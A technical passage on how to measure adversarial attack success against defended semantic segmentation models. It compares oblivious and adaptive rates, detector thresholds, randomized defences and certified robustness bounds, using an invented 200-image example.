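Damage scores describe what an attack did to a label map. For a defended model, the evaluator also has to state which system the attacker worked on while preparing the attack. Let $f$ be the undefended model and $D$ the complete defended system. For each test image, let $x^f$ be the attacked image that the attacker computes against $f$ alone, and $x^D$ the one computed against $D$ with all its parts. Let $S(D,x')$ be 1 if the image $x'$ meets the chosen damage criterion on $D$, and 0 otherwise. Over $N$ images,

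$$\text{oblivious rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}S(D,x_i^{f}),\qquad \text{adaptive rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}S(D,x_i^{D})$$

Both formulas measure attack success on the defended system and differ only in the attacked images they use. The evaluator also needs the success rate of the images $x^f$ on $f$ itself as a baseline, because an attack that fails on the undefended model can't show whether the defence works.

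### An example with 200 images

Suppose a street-scene model has a detector that rejects suspicious images. An evaluator attacks 200 images and counts an image as damaged if the model's pixel accuracy on it falls below 50%. An attack succeeds if the image is damaged and the detector does not reject it.

PGD on the bare model damages 190 images, but the detector flags 184 of them. Six attacks succeed, so the oblivious rate is 3%. The evaluator then includes the detector in the attack's objective. The new attack damages fewer images, 150, because it uses part of its budget to evade the detector. The detector flags only 60 of these, so 90 attacks succeed and the adaptive rate is 45%.

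The adaptive attack succeeds fifteen times as often as the non-adaptive one, although it does less damage (75% against 95%). Chance does not plausibly explain the difference in success rates, since the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 38–52% for the adaptive attack and 1–6% for the non-adaptive one.

### Counting damage and detection together

For a detector with suspicion score $d$ and threshold $\tau$, the joint success rate is

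$$J=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[x_i' \text{ is damaged and } d(x_i')\le\tau\big]$$

The evaluator sets $\tau$ on clean images before running any attack, so that the detector flags a fixed share of them, such as 5%.

Separate figures for damage and detection do not determine $J$. If an attack damages 120 of 200 images and 100 go unflagged, the number both damaged and unflagged could be anything from 20 to 100. It may well be near the low end, because images that an attack barely affects tend to look clean. Maag and colleagues found that FGSM attacks with smaller budgets, which changed fewer pixels, were harder to detect.

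They report damage and detection separately. Their average detection accuracy uses the best of 40 thresholds, chosen after seeing the results, but a deployed detector needs a threshold set in advance. They also report the share of attacks caught at a 5% false-alarm rate, which is a better guide. On one network, their detectors did poorly against untargeted iterated FGSM, even though the attack was strong and not designed to evade them. It produced maps with only a few classes and large regions of low uncertainty.

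Xiao and colleagues set their patch detector's threshold at the lowest agreement between patches that they saw on a set of clean images. This gives no false alarms on those images, but the false alarm rate on new images could be higher.

A false-alarm rate of 5% may suit a website that can ask for another picture. At that rate, a detector checking 30 frames per second from a car's camera would raise 90 false alarms a minute, so it would need a much lower rate and would miss more attacks. For defences that reject inputs, Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting how accuracy on clean images changes with the threshold.

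### Where black-box attacks belong

An attacker who queries the defended system gets feedback from the defence, even if the attacker does not know it exists. Such an attack therefore does not count towards the oblivious rate, which covers only attacks computed against the undefended model.

| Attacker's access | Does not know the defence | Knows the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Has the weights | Follows the bare model's gradients: oblivious rate | Attacks the model and defence together: adaptive rate |
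| Queries the defended system | Adapts through feedback: separate rate, with the query budget | Designs the search around the defence: black-box adaptive rate |
| Has only a surrogate | Attacks an ordinary surrogate: oblivious transfer rate | Adds a copy of the defence to the surrogate: adaptive transfer rate |

Feedback helps an attacker evade a defence only if the defence changes the response to a query. If a detector rejects flagged images, the attacker learns which changes to avoid. If it instead alerts an operator and returns the usual label map, the attacker may end the search with an image that the detector has already flagged.

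A query attack can also produce a true oblivious rate if the attacker queries the model without its defence. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) ran four score-based attacks on an unprotected image classifier to make it label cats as dogs, then compressed the finished images as JPEGs. Only 15.3% of the Square Attack images and 2.0% of the SimBA images kept nearly all of the classifier's confidence in "dog". ECLIPSE, the paper's own attack, which smooths its estimated gradients, reached 18.7%.

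These figures probably understate the danger to a service that compresses every upload, because the attack's search would then discard changes that compression removes. Panebianco and colleagues also trained detectors on examples of each attack. The detectors had an AUC of 0.96 for Square Attack and 0.50 for ECLIPSE, which is no better than guessing. In that test the defender had adapted to the attacks, but the attackers knew nothing about the detectors.

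### What to divide by

Carlini and colleagues note that some papers count an attack as successful only if the model classified the original image correctly, while others count any change of label. For segmentation, the nearest equivalent to the stricter rule is to leave out images whose clean maps already meet the damage criterion. Suppose 10 of the 200 images did, and all 10 were among the 90 adaptive successes. The attack would then have succeeded on only 80 of 190 eligible images, or 42%.

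Dividing by the number of damaged images gives only the evasion rate among those images. In the example, 90 of the 150 images that the adaptive attack damaged got past the detector, which is 60%. An attack that damaged only two images would score 100% if both got past the detector. The evaluator should therefore choose the eligible images before running any attack and use the same set for every rate.

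The baseline should appear next to the oblivious rate because a weak attack can also produce a 3% rate. If the attack damaged only 12 images and the detector missed 6 of them, the defence would have stopped only half of the damaging attacks.

Measuring targeted attacks requires a similar choice at the level of pixels. Maag and colleagues tried to make models predict the label map of a different street scene, and counted the share of pixels labelled wrongly. The scores were around 50%, possibly because road and buildings occupy much the same places in both maps. Even an attack that reproduced the target perfectly would get no credit for those pixels. Xiao and colleagues avoid this problem in their transfer tests by excluding pixels where the target map agrees with the true one.

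### Scoring a random defence

If a defence makes new random choices for each submission, the same attacked image can fail once and succeed the next time. An evaluator should submit each finished image many times and estimate its success probability, $p_i$. If the draws are independent, an attacker who may submit it $r$ times succeeds at least once with probability

$$1-(1-p_i)^r$$

The average of the $p_i$ does not determine the success rate after repeated submissions. Suppose two defences both have an average of 30%. Against the first, every image succeeds 30% of the time, so submitting each image ten times raises the success rate to 97%. Against the second, 30% of the images always succeed and the rest never do, so the rate stays at 30% however often the attacker tries.

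An attacker may need only one success to get a picture past an online filter, but fooling a car for ten frames in a row is much harder. If the attack has an independent 30% chance of working on each frame, it would work on all ten about six times in a million.

The damage criterion should apply to each map the system returns, because averaging can hide successful attacks. If an image's pixel accuracy is 20% on half of the submissions and 90% on the other half, the average is 55%, which is above the 50% threshold even though half of the submissions succeed. Clean images should get the same number of submissions, because a defence that ruins a clean map 5% of the time has about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten tries.

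The evaluator needs to score with random draws that the attack did not use, since an attack can fit the draws it has seen. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep some information secret if it is easy to replace and if queries do not reveal it. This covers fresh random draws, as long as the attacker knows their distribution. It does not cover a single random vector that the defender adds to every output, because an attacker can find that vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

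### Whether to report the oblivious rate

Carlini and colleagues reject the study of attackers who do not know the defence, and call resistance to non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient". They argue that researchers need to know a system's greatest vulnerability, whether the aim is to stop criminals, estimate worst-case behaviour or compare machines with people.

If resistance to oblivious attacks is necessary, testing for it can still rule out a defence. Had the oblivious attack in the example succeeded 80% of the time, the evaluator could have rejected the detector without building an adaptive attack. The gap between 3% and 45% also shows how much of the protection depends on the attacker not knowing about the defence.

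Reporting the rate is also useful for some deployments. DarkSAM's universal perturbations work on many images, so people who could not compute one could still share and use them. An operator might reasonably want to know how many of these ready-made attacks a JPEG step would stop.

Carlini and colleagues accept that a defence's purpose affects how to test it. A spam filter whose attackers cannot reach the model needs a different evaluation from a self-driving car's vision system. Carlini and colleagues still assume an informed attacker in both cases, which seems right, because an operator can control who has the weights much more easily than who has read about the defence. Panebianco and colleagues call white-box attacks unrealistic, but attackers without access to the model may still know about the defence.

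It is doubtful that Maag and colleagues' private detector counts as secret under the two conditions above. An attacker could probably get a similar detector by training one on the same features, and if the service refuses flagged images, the attacker learns something about the detector's threshold from each refusal.

The oblivious rate is therefore useful as a minimum test or as a measure of protection against particular existing attacks, but it should accompany the adaptive rate, not replace it.

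### When the two rates are equal

If both rates in the example had been 3%, knowing about the detector might have given the attacker no advantage, or the adaptive attack might have been poor. Tramèr and colleagues found that developers often took an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence and reused it without adjusting it to their own.

If an adaptive attack has a lower success rate than an oblivious one, there is certainly a mistake, since an informed attacker can always submit the oblivious images. Equal rates are unsurprising when both are close to the baseline, because the defence has almost no effect.

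The patch detector of Xiao and colleagues is the clearest segmentation example of a defence that worked equally well whether or not the attacker knew about it, with an AUC near 100% in both cases. They also varied the number of patches that each side used and found that 50 pairs were enough for the detector. Including more patches in the attack took much more computation, so the attacker may simply have needed more computing time.

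In this situation, Carlini and colleagues recommend fixing the random choices and attacking again. Here the detector would use the same patches every time, and the attacker would know them. If the attack still failed, the attack itself would probably be flawed, and the high AUC would be weak evidence that the detector is robust.

### Certificates for segmentation

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated distance can change a given result. It holds whatever the attacker knows, because it covers every perturbation within that distance, including those nobody could find in practice.

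Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, introduced SegCertify, which adds random noise to the image and lets the model vote on each pixel:

1. The system runs the model on 10 copies of the image with Gaussian noise of strength $\sigma$ and guesses each pixel's most likely class.
2. It runs the model on at least 100 new noisy copies and counts how often each pixel gets the guessed class.
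3. If the counts show that the class's true probability exceeds a threshold $\tau$, the system certifies the label. Otherwise it abstains on that pixel.

The certified radius, measured as a Euclidean ($\ell_2$) distance, is

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

With $\sigma=0.25$ and $\tau=0.75$, this is $0.25\times0.67=0.17$. In the worst case, the model gives the right class whenever the noise along the attacker's direction is below $0.67\sigma$, which happens 75% of the time. Moving the image a distance $r$ in that direction lowers this probability to $\Phi(0.67-r/\sigma)$, which reaches one half at $r=0.67\sigma$. The class keeps its majority for any smaller $r$.

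Fischer and colleagues prove only that a certified pixel's class keeps the majority throughout this radius, although their theorem states that the pixel's output stays the same. In the worst case just described, even a small perturbation takes the probability below 75%, and the system would abstain. An attacker within the radius therefore cannot change a certified label to another class, but may be able to make the system abstain.

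The guarantee also has a confidence level. A Cityscapes image has about 2.1 million pixels, so if each test had a 0.1% chance of error, an image could contain around 2,000 false certificates. SegCertify corrects for the number of tests so that, with 99.9% confidence, every certificate in an image is valid. This correction requires many votes per pixel. A pixel with a true probability of exactly 75% would win 100 votes out of 100 with a probability of about $3\times10^{-13}$, which is below the permitted error of 0.001 divided among 2.1 million pixels. At a threshold of 95%, the same unanimous vote has a probability of 0.6%, which is too high to certify the pixel, so Fischer and colleagues used 500 copies there.

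On 100 Cityscapes images, an ordinary HRNet had a pixel accuracy of 97%, and a version trained on noisy images had 91%. SegCertify certified 88% at a radius of 0.17 and took 93 seconds per image. With smaller images inside the network and more noise, SegCertify certified 77% at a radius of 0.82.

These radii are much smaller than the budgets in most attack papers. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.17 spread evenly over a whole Cityscapes image changes each value by about a sixtieth of one brightness level. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a distance of about 79. The $\ell_2$ budget that Qu and colleagues used against SegCertify was about twelve times the larger of the two radii, so their attack does not contradict the certificates.

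### Faster certificates and other guarantees

Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, avoid the voting by limiting how fast the network's output can change. If moving the image a distance $r$ can move the full set of scores by at most $Lr$, a correct pixel whose top two scores differ by $m$ is safe up to a distance of

$$r_{\text{pixel}}=\frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

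All pixels share the same limit on the output change. To flip several at once, an attacker with budget $\epsilon$ needs the squares of their radii to add up to at most $\epsilon^2$. If four pixels each have a radius of 0.06 and the budget is 0.1, the attacker might flip any one of them, but at most two together, because $2\times0.06^2=0.0072$ is below the squared budget of 0.01 and $3\times0.06^2=0.0108$ is above it. Adding the squared radii from smallest to largest, and stopping before the total exceeds $\epsilon^2$, gives the largest number of pixels that could flip.

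The certificate takes one run of the network, about 0.1 seconds, and has no random sampling error. On Cityscapes at a radius of 0.1, it guaranteed 81.8% pixel accuracy. When Massena and colleagues counted SegCertify's abstentions as errors, it reached 83.1%, using 80 runs of a different network and about a minute per image. At a radius of 0.17, the new certificate fell to 77.3%, while SegCertify with 120 runs reached 84.8%.

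A model can have high certified accuracy but a very weak guarantee for small classes. Massena and colleagues also certified the IoU of the "person" class on Cityscapes. The IoU was 47.4% on clean images, but the guaranteed minimum was 31.8% at a radius of 0.01 and 3.8% at 0.1.

Massena and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing works better when computing time is plentiful, especially with diffusion models, as in *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023).

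Some newer guarantees are meant for natural variations between images rather than for attacks. In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) shape the noise to match the differences between an image and its 500 nearest neighbours in a dataset. On portraits, with the noise setting at 0.5, they certified 84.3% of pixels, compared with 26.9% for ordinary noise. But the two certified regions differ in shape and size, and the new one contains only combinations of natural variations, so an ordinary adversarial perturbation would almost certainly fall outside it. The proof also assumes that the noise stays fitted to the clean image, whereas a deployed system would receive only the attacked image and have to fit the noise to that image's neighbours.

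### Bounding robustness from both sides

An attack shows that accuracy can fall at least as far as the attack pushed it, and a certificate shows that it cannot fall below a certain level. If $A(\epsilon)$ is the accuracy under the best possible attack with budget $\epsilon$, then

$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;A(\epsilon)\;\le\;\text{accuracy under the attacks tried}$$

For example, if a certificate guarantees 70% and the strongest attack leaves 82%, the true value lies between the two, and a better attack or proof can narrow that range. Both figures must come from the same model, images, metric and kind of budget, so SegCertify's results for HRNet cannot be compared with SEA's for PIR-AT.

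Massena and colleagues made such a comparison on 500 photographs of cats and dogs, keeping the worst result of three segmentation attacks on each image. The certificate was tight at small budgets, but the gap between it and the attack results widened as the budget grew. One reason is that the certificate allows for changes in the output that no real image could produce. The attacks may also have missed more damaging perturbations.

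For success rates, the bounds are reversed, so attacks give the minimum and certificates give the maximum. If a certificate for the street-scene model rules out damage on 8 of the 200 images, no attack can succeed on more than 192, or 96%. A certificate that ruled out damage on 20 images would have to be wrong, because the PGD attack damaged 190.

### A model results table

The table completes the invented example. All rows use the same 200 images, perturbation budget and damage criterion, and the detector flags 5% of clean images. The row for query attacks assumes a label-only attacker who does not know about the detector but sees its refusals. The combined row counts an image if any attack on the defended system succeeded. The oblivious attack adds 2 images to the 90 from the adaptive attack, and the query attack adds 4 more.

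| Test | What the attacker works on | Images damaged | Damaged and unflagged | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, detector switched off | Bare model | 190 | – | 95% |
| Oblivious, white-box | Bare model | 190 | 6 | 3% |
| Label-only, 1,000 queries | Replies from the defended system | 70 | 40 | 20% |
| Adaptive, white-box | Model and detector together | 150 | 90 | 45% |
| Best attack on each image | Any of the three above | – | 96 | 48% |
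| Certificate | Every perturbation within the budget | at most 192 | at most 192 | at most 96% |
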